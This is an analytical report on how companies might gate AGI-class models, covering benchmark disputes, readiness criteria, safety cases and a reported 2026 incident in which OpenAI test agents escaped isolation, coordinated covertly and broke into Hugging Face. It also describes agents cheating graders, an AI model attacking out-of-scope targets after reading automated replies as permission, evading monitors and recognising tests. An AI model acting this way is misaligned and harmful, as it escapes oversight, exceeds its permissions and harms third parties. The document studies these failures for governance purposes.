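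These percentages don't show that Astra outperforms people, because they measure only how often it succeeded and not how often a professional would have. OpenAI left GDPval, the test that might have helped most, out of both the launch announcement and the system card, the technical report that accompanies a model. Tech Trenches, which noticed the omission, accepts that it proves nothing either way. On Artificial Analysis's version of GDPval, Astra ranked well below Sol's earlier rank. A model's rank depends on which competitors it faces, so the drop does not show that Astra is worse than people at office work, but it does make OpenAI's case for "most economically valuable work" harder to accept without further evidence. Astra may meet the Charter's definition, but the launch did not establish that it does.

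*Levels of AGI* gives a different answer. Astra is obviously more capable than the chatbots that the Google DeepMind researchers rated as Emerging AGI in 2023, so it is at least level 1 AGI. It is unclear whether Astra has reached level 2, which requires matching the median skilled adult at most cognitive tasks, because the published benchmarks cover only some of those tasks. If a company had required board approval for "AGI, as defined in *Levels of AGI*" without specifying a level, its directors would have had to vote on a chatbot in 2023.

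Testing against a third definition, based on how well a system learns, gave two different results on the same day. Astra scored 62.7 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 with ARC Prize's standard harness, the software that passes information between the model and the test, and 99.9 per cent with another harness, the Provider Adapter. The standard harness discards the model's private reasoning after every move so that ARC Prize can compare models from different companies on equal terms. The Provider Adapter lets Astra keep its reasoning between moves. With it, Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of the levels.

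The fairer score depends on the comparison. People remember what they have just tried, so 99.9 per cent may be the better figure for comparing Astra with humans, while 62.7 per cent is better for comparing it with other developers' models. Hendrycks and colleagues might object further, since they warn that developers can use extra tools and large amounts of text in a model's short-term memory to hide that it does not learn permanently. The harness alone can also change the score a great deal. Franzen (2026) notes in *Welcome to the AGI era* that in August the chipmaker Nvidia reported 100 per cent on all 25 of the test's public environments using software it had built around a model.

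ARC Prize declined to call the result AGI under either harness. Its president, Greg Kamradt, wrote that ARC Prize had said when it launched ARC-AGI-3 that a perfect score would not prove AGI. The test's environments are closed and follow fixed rules, unlike the world people work in. He still described Astra as "meaningful progress towards generalization".

According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI claims GPT-6 Astra is an ethereal 'Alien Mind' with AGI-like qualities*, Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, called GPT-6 Astra AGI, but he had already said in March that AGI had been achieved. OpenAI trained the model on 100,000 Nvidia processors. Huang may well believe what he says, but he benefits when customers think that buying more of his chips produces AGI, so a board should not rely on his judgement.

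OpenAI made no formal declaration of AGI, and Business Standard found none in the launch materials. *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026), citing The New Stack, reports that when a reporter asked Brockman about AGI, he said the term no longer triggered anything in a contract and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Neither the OpenAI Foundation's board nor the company's appears to have declared Astra or any other system to be AGI by early December 2026. By then, OpenAI's description of its structure no longer mentioned the Foundation's power to do so.

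Two days before the launch, OpenAI formally classed Astra as Critical in cybersecurity because a written rule required a finding. No comparable rule covered AGI, so the company's president could announce an AGI era without anyone there having to do anything differently.

### "Super intelligence" in American law

A government could supply the missing definition, and the United States has begun a process that might do so. On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (2026). Federal agencies must now write "super intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" or "AI" in their letters, websites, reports and policy documents. Existing regulations and contracts keep the old words. According to Mondaq's *The White House Adopts "Super Intelligence" Terminology And Launches SI-Powered America.gov* (2026), the official reason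 is that today's frontier systems can do far more than people imagined when they coined the older term.

The order's interim definition, however, gives "super intelligence" the meaning that "artificial intelligence" already had in federal law, so it isn't limited to frontier systems. The law firm Wiley's *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"* summarises that meaning as a machine-based system that, for objectives set by people, can make predictions, recommendations or decisions that influence real or virtual environments. This includes spam filters. Croxton (2026), in *Super Intelligence*, notes that Trump borrowed an existing term of art. Researchers generally use the term for AI far beyond human ability, which may not exist yet, but the order also applies it to software that people have used for decades.

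The order also gave Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days, until 28 November, to send the president draft legislation with a new definition. Kratsios had to consider whether it should modify, expand or replace the existing one. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) points out that the order does not specify whether the proposal will become public, and that only Congress can change the definition in the statute. No proposal appears to have become public by early December. Kratsios may have met the deadline privately, missed it, or recommended leaving the definition alone.

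Whatever he proposed will face a difficult Congress. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November and will take control in January. It also describes a Politico report that Representative Lori Trahan is reworking the FRONTIER Act to require disclosure and audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. If her version passes, federal law could regulate recursive self-improvement, one of the most serious possibilities, without defining AGI or superintelligence.

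Trump has meanwhile promised to go further than the order. IBTimes UK's *Trump Calls AI "A Very Bad and Inaccurate Name"* (2026) notes that the order applies to the executive branch and does not prohibit private companies or the public from using the term AI. On 27 October he wrote that his administration would soon ban the term in "all relevant documents, and everything else". In late November he said the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates listed companies, would make "super intelligence" mandatory. The Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of 'super intelligence' term* (2026) reports that neither the White House nor the regulator immediately gave details. A binding rule would probably require a formal process that weighs costs against benefits, and companies could challenge it as compelled speech.

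If the rule took effect, a listed developer might have to call its customer-service chatbot "super intelligence" in investor documents while its internal rules used the term only for a system it had promised not to build without a vote. Arnold & Porter already advise companies to choose their words carefully in filings and proposals to the government, and to keep the original terms when they cite existing laws. A company's approval rule needs similar care. If Larkfield required board approval for "super intelligence" without defining it, and someone read the term as federal agencies now use it, the board would have to vote on ordinary software such as a spam filter.

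### A test fixed beforehand

Disputes about the Charter's definition or about Astra persist because people choose how to interpret "AGI" after they have seen the system. A company could avoid this by writing down beforehand the tasks, the people whose work the model must beat, the highest acceptable cost, the help the model may have, and the passing score. Someone with no stake in the result would then run the test.

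The Astra launch shows why it matters who runs the test. A draft sent to news organisations gave Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score as 98.6 per cent, but the published page gave 99.9 per cent. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, doctoral researchers at Stanford University, noticed that OpenAI also cut Astra's reported rate of false statements from 4.2 to 2.0 per cent after the launch, then changed it back. They attributed such changes to "benchmaxxing", the practice of rerunning tests with slightly different prompts or computing budgets to find the highest score. Each revision may have an innocent explanation. But if a threshold lay between two of the figures, the developer would effectively decide which side of it the model fell on.

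ARC Prize came closer to what a board would need. It said at the start what a perfect score would not prove, and it published the score from its own harness beside the much higher one. But OpenAI's launch announcement quoted Kamradt calling Astra the best model ARC Prize had ever tested. Directors would be wise to prefer a tester who plays no part in the launch, though the quote is not evidence of bias.

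Fixing the score in advance is hard because test results depend partly on luck. Larkfield wants its rule to cover any model that can do at least half of ordinary office projects, but its test uses a sample of only 200. A model that could do exactly half would finish 100 on average, but the number would vary with the projects in the sample. The standard deviation, a measure of the typical variation, is the square root of 200 × ½ × ½, or about 7, so the model would finish between 86 and 114 about 95 per cent of the time. Larkfield's earlier scores of 94 and 106 both fall within that range, so they do not even prove that the better tools helped.

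A bigger test would reduce the uncertainty. With 2,000 projects, the same model would nearly always score between 48 and 52 per cent. But Larkfield would also need professionals to do the projects for comparison, which would take one person about 40 years at a week per project. Larkfield could instead keep the 200 projects and lower the trigger to 86. It would then miss a model that could do half of all office projects only about one time in 50, but the board would sometimes meet to discuss a model that fell short. OpenAI accepts a similar risk of false alarms when it treats a model as over a capability threshold because it cannot rule that out.

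Developers who know the test projects can also train their models on them, and a model trained this way may do well on the test but badly at work. The outside tester therefore has to keep the projects secret and replace them regularly. To keep the standard the same, it could give each new set to the same kind of professionals and adjust the trigger if they find the projects easier or harder than the previous set.

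Larkfield's directors can adopt such a rule without settling what AGI is. Someone who believes that AGI must be able to nurse patients or build houses would reject a test made up of office projects, and the Charter's wording would support them. But the company can send a model to its board at 86 projects without claiming that it would have been a different kind of system at 85, just as a country can set the voting age at 18 without claiming that everyone grows up on that birthday. The directors only have to agree on the threshold before they see the score, and on who may change it afterwards.

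## Can readiness criteria be written before the system exists?

Larkfield's directors can use a fixed test to determine when they have to vote on a model, but they need readiness criteria to judge whether approval is justified. When they write the rule, most of these criteria concern a system that nobody has built.

Miles Brundage, OpenAI's senior adviser for AGI readiness, studied whether the company and the rest of the world could manage the systems OpenAI was trying to build. When he resigned in October 2024, he wrote that "neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab is ready", and that the world wasn't either. He doubted that OpenAI's leaders would disagree, and he treated whether anyone was on track to be ready in time as a separate question. His verdict was hard to check because OpenAI had thresholds for particular dangers but had published no list of conditions that would show it was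 ready for AGI.

### Early rules and unknown systems

A company that writes its criteria early doesn't yet know which answer will be expensive. Suppose Larkfield never set a pass mark for its monitoring software, and the monitors catch 91 of the 100 planted acts of sabotage. Improving them would take three months and cost $2 billion in lost sales. Managers could argue that 90 was always a sensible pass mark, or that the nine missed acts were minor, and they might sincerely believe it. If the company had already set the pass mark at 95, the managers would have to openly ask the directors to lower it.

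Early criteria also give researchers something to build towards. OpenAI gave this as a reason for revising its Preparedness Framework in 2025, since safeguards for stronger models would need more company-wide planning. Even a flawed standard may be better than none. Lehane (2026), writing as OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, asked Congress for mandatory capability-based requirements in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, and preferred "meaningful action over policy perfection".

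A rule written early can become outdated because it describes the systems its writers know. Many developers watch for sabotage with software that reads a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out while it works. Requiring such software made sense when models had to write out their reasoning to do anything difficult. But OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra can do far more without writing any reasoning than earlier models could. Tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) suggest that the length of task a model can manage this way may have grown about tenfold. Astra is also better at controlling what it writes. A company could follow the old rule exactly and get much less protection from it than before.

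Early rules can also be too strict. Larkfield might have required a person to approve every command its model runs, which was reasonable when the model ran 50 a day but is unworkable when it runs 50,000.

### How Astra became OpenAI's first Critical model

OpenAI's framework defined the trigger early but left the readiness criteria for later, requiring development to halt once the trigger was met until the company had specified them. In April 2025, OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical, but it had not published an update by August 2026.

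On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra. It had reached that conclusion the night before, based on a few days of test results and expert opinion. It restricted Astra's access to networks and tools, strengthened the encryption of the model's weights (the numbers produced by training that make up the model), and began monitoring every use in which Astra could act through tools. It also paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet the new requirements.

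Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced the rewrite of the framework and described a more precise rule than any in the framework. When a monitor detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages staff, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

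In a post on 1 September, OpenAI designated Astra as Critical. Astra had scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. Those flaws might have been in Astra's training data, so OpenAI built a new test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. Astra did far better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol and used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led sessions, it also broke out of a hardened web browser and took full control of a hardened operating system. OpenAI said in the same post that it believed Astra's safeguards were sufficient for release, which began two days later.

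This order of events made the halt rule hard to apply. Work on Astra continued at a reduced scale. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI's chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*, the computing power allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2 per cent in the week after 7 August, while the allocation to other models rose by 17.2 per cent.

OpenAI can reply that the framework's halt applied only until the company had specified Critical safeguards, and that it specified them in August, weeks before the designation. OpenAI did act early, since it could have waited for a firm finding before imposing any controls. But it never revised the framework to include those safeguards, so the reply depends on counting a list in a blog post as a standard. If a company may announce on the same day that a model is Critical and that its safeguards are good enough, the halt never has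 to take effect. Larkfield could close this gap by starting the halt as soon as it cannot rule out that a model has crossed the threshold, and by having someone other than the research team decide when to end it.

### OpenAI's reasons and the critics' reply

OpenAI considered two dangers, that people would misuse Astra and that Astra would attack something on its own initiative.

OpenAI relied on several layers of protection against misuse. In tests with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's refusals, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of forbidden hacking requests, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Separate software also looks for such requests, and at first only a small group of testers would get Astra's most advanced hacking abilities. These other layers matter because, if each attempt were independent, an attacker who tried ten times would have about a 60 per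 cent chance of getting past Astra's refusals at least once.

To address the risk of unauthorised action, OpenAI cited its finding that Astra stayed within its permitted limits far more reliably than Sol. It also installed monitors that check the model's reasoning and actions and can stop it. OpenAI tested its earlier safeguards retrospectively and believes the ones it used for released products would have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, had they been running.

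OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on release day, weakens part of this argument. Astra is less likely than Sol to put incriminating information in its written reasoning, and it sometimes succeeded in evading the monitors when researchers told it to. OpenAI replied that these were mostly tests in which Astra had been asked to evade them, and that it relied mainly on Astra behaving well, with monitoring as a second layer.

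Not For Private Gain (2026) objects that OpenAI's protections for Astra were "being improvised at the moment of need" rather than drawn from standards written beforehand. OpenAI had promised to review the framework at least once a year, yet the text was 17 months old and did not reflect the company's restructuring. The critics credit OpenAI with recognising the problem, but they think a framework that needs rewriting after a serious incident isn't working. They also point out that the company's Frontier Governance Framework omits the promise to halt at Critical. OpenAI can face penalties under Californian law for breaking that document, so its most demanding promise is in the one with less legal force.

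The critics are right about the sequence, though that doesn't show the safeguards were inadequate. Safeguards devised in August 2026 could take account of the Hugging Face break-in, in which agents that were supposed to be isolated passed messages to one another on an improvised board. A list written in April 2025 would probably not have mentioned that. The drawback of waiting was that the company judged its own safeguards when it had a product ready to launch. The 1 September announcement gives the 91.5 per cent refusal rate but no minimum, so a reader cannot tell whether 85 per cent would have delayed the release.

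### Anthropic's pause pledge and Magic's coding score

In its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, Anthropic made the promise that OpenAI's critics wanted. It would pause training or withhold a model if it could not put the required safeguards in place. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that promise. According to Semafor and the newsletter Transformer, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

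One of Anthropic's reasons was that its models had become good enough at biology to pass most of the quick tests for dangerous knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low. Passing did not show that the risk was high either, and by the time a long laboratory study could finish, a more powerful model was available. Anthropic also argued that one company could not achieve some of the strongest safeguards alone, such as security against determined governments, and that governments had been slower to act than it had hoped. It also argued that if a careful developer stopped while others continued, the least careful ones would set the pace.

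These reasons aren't equally strong. Nobody could have known when writing the rule that the biology tests would be ambiguous. Competition was foreseeable, because Anthropic had rivals in 2023 and could expect them to keep going. A promise to stop even when stopping puts a company at a disadvantage is mainly useful when rivals carry on. Still, Anthropic's argument about pace would be a good one if a lone pause made everyone less safe. Larkfield's directors faced the same problem when their rival was about to release.

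Early rules are easier to bend than their supporters suggest, because a company can replace the whole document. METR found that developers openly say they may update their policies as their understanding improves. Anthropic's early pledge did make the change visible, because the company had to explain itself in public, which it would not have had to do without the pledge.

Magic, which develops coding models, had a much narrower trigger. Its *AGI Readiness Policy* (2024) used LiveCodeBench, a collection of recent programming contest problems. If a Magic model solved more than 50 per cent of them at the end of a training run, staff would tell the company's leaders and board, and the company would begin testing for dangerous capabilities. If those tests weren't ready, Magic would halt development until they were.

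The figure looked demanding at the time, because the best public model on Magic's list, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 48.8 per cent. In January 2025 the Chinese developer DeepSeek reported 65.9 per cent for its R1 model and 63.4 per cent for OpenAI's o1. The benchmark keeps adding problems, so scores from different months aren't strictly comparable, but both models exceeded the figure by more than 13 points, so leading models had almost certainly passed it within about six months. Magic's rule covered only its own models, and the company does not appear to have announced that one of them triggered it.

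Magic had in effect set its trigger at slightly better than the best public model of mid-2024. That is a poor measure of danger, and an even poorer one of AGI. It was a reasonable trigger for starting proper tests, because a simple trigger that goes off too early does little harm, but it would have been a poor basis for deciding whether to release a model.

### Why test results are weak evidence of readiness

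Better tests than coding contests have similar problems. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need to do tasks that the model completes half the time. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable because METR's set of tasks isn't hard enough. METR put an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. If Larkfield had written a rule in 2024 that any model with a time horizon above 40 hours needed a board vote, the directors could not now use METR's test to determine whether they had to vote.

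AISI spent five months building a harder test, Zero Energy, a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would break into it. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every run it finished, and GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra two weeks before AISI published these results, though TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli* relays OpenAI's explanation that AISI had tested an earlier version that lacked the public version's stricter safeguards.

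Even this result is hard to turn into a statement about the model. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists several ways the test was easier than a real attack. No human defenders were watching, one standard Windows protection was off, and a mistake in the network's router gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. AISI still treats the results as a minimum, because it thinks better tools, a bigger budget or a human guide could improve them. It has found separately that raising the limit on computing power changes how capable a model appears, so a score depends on that limit as well as on the tools.

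Apollo Research had three days to test a nearly finished version of Astra. In 50.6 per cent of samples at the highest reasoning setting, the model wrote that it might be under evaluation. Apollo concluded that, given this awareness and the short time, low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence either way. Disguising a test better is difficult. When AISI put an AI agent in an isolated environment and took steps to hide where it was, the agent still worked out the institute's name and the identity of one of the people running it.

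The four tests in the table below checked whether Astra respects limits, and their results differed widely. All four took place before or shortly after release.

| Test | What the model faced | Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, planted targets | Very hard hacking tasks, with a forbidden target nearby that offered a shortcut; cyber safeguards off | Attacked it in 0 per cent of runs | 55.4 per cent |
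| AISI, outside software | Hard security tasks in a simulation that seemed to offer internet access; cyber classifiers off | Completed an out-of-scope attack in 29.2 per cent of runs | 6.3 per cent |
| Apollo Research, data labels | A simulated research task that tempted the model to falsify data | Falsified labels in 0.17 per cent of runs | 36 per cent |
| OpenAI, past coding work | 54,218 real internal tasks, replayed with simulated tools | Serious misbehaviour flagged in 0.063 per cent | 0.135 per cent |

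Astra did better than its predecessor on three tests and much worse on one. A board that saw only OpenAI's planted-target test would have seen a perfect score. That test was fair, since OpenAI built it after the Hugging Face incident and says it did not train Astra on similar traps. But it covered two planted services during one unusual kind of task. Astra had more room to choose its own targets in AISI's version, and it used that room.

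Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra often asked for permission before attacking and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. Sometimes it took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. When AISI stated explicitly that only the local environment was in scope, complete attacks became rare but did not disappear.

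The reported size of the problem also differs between sources. OpenAI's system card gives 60 of 499 runs, or 12 per cent, for what appears to be the same evaluation, and 2 of 500 with the clearer instructions. AISI may have changed the test or counted differently before it published its figure of 29.2 per cent. If a company had required a rate below 20 per cent for release, the system would have passed on OpenAI's figure and failed on AISI's.

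AISI considers simulation awareness the main limitation of its result. A model that recognises the simulation may attack because it treats the attack as harmless, which would make the 29.2 per cent figure too pessimistic. OpenAI's zero could be too optimistic if a model avoids failures because it recognises a test. Six days after the release, OpenAI amended the system card to stress that the absence of failures in a test does not establish that a model is reliable elsewhere.

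### How many clean trials are enough

Suppose none of these problems existed, and Larkfield's directors wanted to know what they could conclude from a clean record. They decide to accept a rate of at most 1 unauthorised attack per 10,000 uses. The research team runs the model *n* times and sees no attack.

If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of getting through one trial without a failure is 1 − *p*, and the chance of getting through *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A high *p* would make a clean record very unlikely. By convention, statisticians rule out any value of *p* that would produce such a record less than 5 per cent of the time, so the highest rate they cannot rule out satisfies

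(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. So 300 clean trials show only, with 95 per cent confidence, that the model fails less than about once in 100 uses. To show that it fails less than once in 10,000, Larkfield needs about 30,000 clean trials. If one trial failed, Larkfield would need about 47,000 in total.

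Running 30,000 trials would be expensive but possible. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy took 15.4 hours and cost $168. At that rate, the trials would cost about $5 million and take about 19 days if Larkfield ran 1,000 at a time. Inventing 30,000 situations that differ in ways that matter would be harder than running them.

The formula assumes that the trials are independent. If Larkfield writes 100 situations and runs each one 300 times, its 30,000 trials cover only 100 situations. If the model's failures depend mostly on the situation, the result is closer to 100 trials without a failure, which is consistent with a failure rate of up to 3 per cent. Agents can also fail together. About 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents that exchanged messages before the Hugging Face break-in joined the attack, and counting those as 700 independent failures would be a mistake.

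The trials must also resemble real use. In one version of its data-labelling test, Apollo explained the harm that inaccurate data would cause, and Astra never falsified a label in 20,000 runs. By the formula, its failure rate with that prompt is below about 1 in 6,700. Without the explanation, Astra falsified labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, or about 1 in 590. The bound is correct for the first prompt but more than ten times too low for the second, which is only slightly different.

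Other weaknesses loosen the bound further. If the grading software detects only half of the failures, 30,000 apparently clean trials support a limit of 1 in 5,000. Discarding every run in which the model mentions a test might remove half of the sample, and would still leave the runs in which it suspected a test but didn't mention it. A low average failure rate may also offer little protection against attackers, because they search for the one request that makes the model fail.

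The formula also doesn't help directors choose the limit. A limit of one failure in 10,000 uses allows 100 failures a day if the system is used a million times a day. That might be tolerable if a failure means sending an email without permission, but not if it means breaking into a hospital.

### Judging a safety case when the system arrives

Direct testing is therefore a poor way to show that a very rare disaster will not happen. The main alternative is a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries used safety cases long before AI developers became interested in them. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes applying the idea while a model is still in training.

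A safety case starts with a claim, breaks it into smaller claims, and attaches evidence to each. Suppose Larkfield wants to let its new model write code for the company. The top claim is that the model will not disable the monitoring software. Beneath it are three supporting claims:

1. The model has no permission to change the monitoring software. The evidence is an attempted break-in by an outside team.
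2. If the model found a way round its permissions, the monitors would notice. The evidence is the test with 100 planted acts of sabotage.
3. If the monitors raised an alarm, a person would stop the model in time. The evidence is a series of unannounced drills.

Suppose the evidence shows that permissions fail at most once in 100 attempts, the monitors miss at most 5 in 100, and staff respond too late at most once in 10. If these failures are independent, all three happen together at most once in 20,000 attempts. A few hundred trials of the separate parts would then support a limit that would take tens of thousands of trials to establish by direct testing.

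The calculation holds only if the three failures are independent. A model that can get round its permissions may also be able to deceive the monitors, and it might act at three in the morning, when staff are slowest to respond. If the three failures tend to occur together, the true risk could be close to 1 in 100, and the separate tests would not reveal it. The safety case helps by stating the assumption of independence in writing, so that a sceptical reader can challenge it.

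Safety cases also adapt to the system. OpenAI's framework suggests several claims a developer might make about a model that could misbehave on its own, for example that it cannot act autonomously, that it reliably follows instructions, or that it has no way to cause harm. In 2024 AISI published a template for arguing that a model lacks the ability to carry out cyberattacks. After Zero Energy, a developer could not honestly make that argument for GPT-6.2 Astra and would have to argue from safeguards instead. A fixed checklist written in 2024 might still have required the old argument.

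A safety case's flexibility is also its main weakness. The developer chooses the claims, gathers the evidence and writes the argument, usually when it already wants to go ahead, so the case can become a search for reasons to approve the system. Britain's Royal Air Force had a safety case for its Nimrod patrol aircraft when one caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people aboard. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review, published in 2009, found that the people who prepared the safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades, and had missed the dangers that caused the fire. AI developers have far less experience than the RAF and no decades-long record of safe operation.

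A safety case doesn't settle how strong its argument must be, either. If nobody has set a limit, reviewers who find a gap have to decide on the spot whether it matters, under the commercial pressure that early criteria were meant to guard against. A safety case also covers a particular system in a particular use. After Larkfield's engineer connected an old model to better tools, any argument that relied on the model's limited abilities would have needed rewriting.

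A company could avoid some of this by setting the rules now and working out how to meet them once the model exists. Without knowing how a future model will reason, Larkfield's directors can decide how much risk they will accept, who will review the argument, and what happens if the reviewers aren't convinced. They could write now that the chance of a disaster from any new model must be below 1 in 10,000 a year, that an outside laboratory must try to refute the safety case, and that the model stays in its test environment until the laboratory has reported and the board has voted. If the researchers couldn't find a convincing argument, the model would stay in the test environment.

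## Should approval come before training, internal use or release?

Larkfield's rule keeps a new model in its test environment until the board votes. This protects people only if the model can do no harm from there and nothing went wrong during its training. A company can require approval before it trains a model, before its own staff use it, or before it releases it to outsiders. Approval before release is the most familiar option, but OpenAI's most serious incident of 2026 began months before anyone would have voted on a release.

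### What each position can prevent

A gate at release can stop customers from misusing a model, and it is the easiest gate to run because the model exists and testers have had time with it. But it does not address risks that arise before release. Suppose Larkfield's researchers start using a new model in April and the directors vote on its release in October. If the model doubles the speed of research, the team makes a year's progress in those six months. The directors can still keep the model from customers, but it will already have helped build a successor that is much further along than they expected. Someone could also steal the model before its release.

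A gate before internal use covers more of this risk. By refusing approval, directors can keep staff from giving the model access to the company's code, its monitoring software and the training of the next model. But staff have to run the model before this gate to test whether it is safe to use, and a capable enough model can do harm during a test.

Only a gate before training can prevent a dangerous model from existing. Developers first train a model to predict text, then train it further with reinforcement learning, often while it runs code and uses other tools. A company could require approval before either stage or partway through one.

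If approval came before training, the directors would have to decide before anyone knew what the model could do. Larkfield's researchers might forecast that their next model will finish between 80 and 140 of the 200 office projects. With a range that wide, the directors couldn't tell whether they were approving an ordinary upgrade or an AGI-class system. They could still ask how much computing power the run will use, how the previous model behaved, and whether a model could get out of the training environment.

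### How agents under test reached Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several models could hack. One of them, a research model about as large as GPT-5.6 Sol, was responsible for most of what followed. Only a few staff used it, and OpenAI never intended to release it. The testers ran the models as agents and switched off some safeguards to see their full ability. Each agent's environment was supposed to be isolated from the internet and from the other agents.

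Between 11 and 13 July, agents broke into Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's technical report, they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own systems on 19 July, connected the two events the next day, and said so publicly on 21 July.

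OpenAI also let in two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in these tests. The roughly 1,200 that used the improvised board exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Many had tasks that the test's writers had not realised were impossible, and these agents looked for a way to cheat. Nobody had asked the agents to access Hugging Face, and they seem to have attacked it mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked.

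OpenAI had several earlier chances to notice.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI's staff did |
|---|---|---|
| 8 to 13 May | During training, one tried and failed to get round a block on internet access; others began leaving notes for one another | OpenAI reports no response at the time |
| 26 May | Reached the internet through an internal service that supplied software packages | Around this time, an internal team saw disallowed internet access and an agent using the message board |
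| 26 to 27 June | Took administrator control of that service during a hacking test | Investigated an alert and traced it to the test; on-call staff advised that stopping the test was not required |
| 4 to 6 July | Overloaded the service until it failed | Found the administrator-level break-in, took the service offline and removed the agents' access |
| 7 to 8 July | Got back onto the internet and rebuilt their message board | Had resumed the tests on 7 July |

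METR mostly examined the period from 7 to 13 July, and OpenAI could redact non-public information from METR's report, so the account of the earlier months comes almost entirely from OpenAI. That account is probably reliable on the main points, since it embarrasses the company. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed some signs and failed to act on others. OpenAI accepts in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that some of these signs "should have triggered an earlier response".

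A release gate could not have prevented the break-in, because nobody planned to release the model. A gate on internal use would probably not have applied either, unless the company counted testing as use.

An earlier gate would not necessarily have helped either. In early July, OpenAI stopped its tests to find and fix the problem, much as it would have done at an approval gate. The leaders handling the incident did not grasp that agents had been cooperating, although another team had seen signs of it in May. They fixed a security flaw and let the tests resume, and the agents were back on the internet within about a day. A board vote on 7 July, based on the same information, would probably have had the same result.

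OpenAI's later review suggests that the trouble started in training. In one of the training runs that contributed to the research model, agents increasingly shared data they were not supposed to. They also probed their environment more often and sometimes earned rewards for the resulting cheating. A check partway through the run might have revealed this.

By 25 July OpenAI had stopped all training and use of the research model. It then isolated its research systems more tightly and extended its monitoring. It also promised clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it, which suggests the rules were unclear when the on-call staff gave their advice in June.

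OpenAI believes its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But while investigating the incident, OpenAI used what it had learned to make its monitors better at spotting this kind of behaviour. The monitors should therefore do well on this incident, and their doing so is weaker evidence that they would catch the next one.

### The pauses of August and September

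After the break-in, OpenAI twice stopped parts of its training. These pauses are the best available examples of something like a training gate.

| | First pause | Second pause |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | The Hugging Face break-in, and signs that Astra might be Critical in cybersecurity | A research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access |
| What stopped | Reinforcement learning on the newest models meant for release | Training, evaluation and internal use of the most capable models |
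| Length | Two weeks, but until 28 August for the largest planned run | 11 days, until 1 October |
| What OpenAI required before restarting | Stronger isolation and wider monitoring; for the largest run, also more evidence that the models behaved as intended | No internet access during training, and repairs to the flaws that its tests had found |

Fortune (2026) reported that smaller training runs, evaluations, other research and work on customer products continued during the first pause. This and the shift in computing power described earlier suggest that a company can stop its riskiest work without going idle.

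On 18 August, OpenAI said it would use smaller runs to gather more evidence of alignment before starting the largest one. On 1 September, it announced that the large run had restarted because the new safety and security requirements were in place. The announcement included good results from tests of Astra's behaviour, but it did not explain what the smaller runs had shown or what result would have kept the large run on hold.

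About three weeks after that restart, a model got onto the internet again, even though OpenAI had just spent weeks sealing off its research systems. The escape was limited, and OpenAI contained it. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* dates the escape to 2 September. This is probably an error for 20 September, when an 11-day pause ending on 1 October must have begun.

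To decide when to restart training, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying that agents escaped, moved between systems and reached the live internet by using unknown software flaws and OpenAI's configuration mistakes. OpenAI fixed these and built what its *Securing our frontier model training environment* calls an "offline world" for its models.

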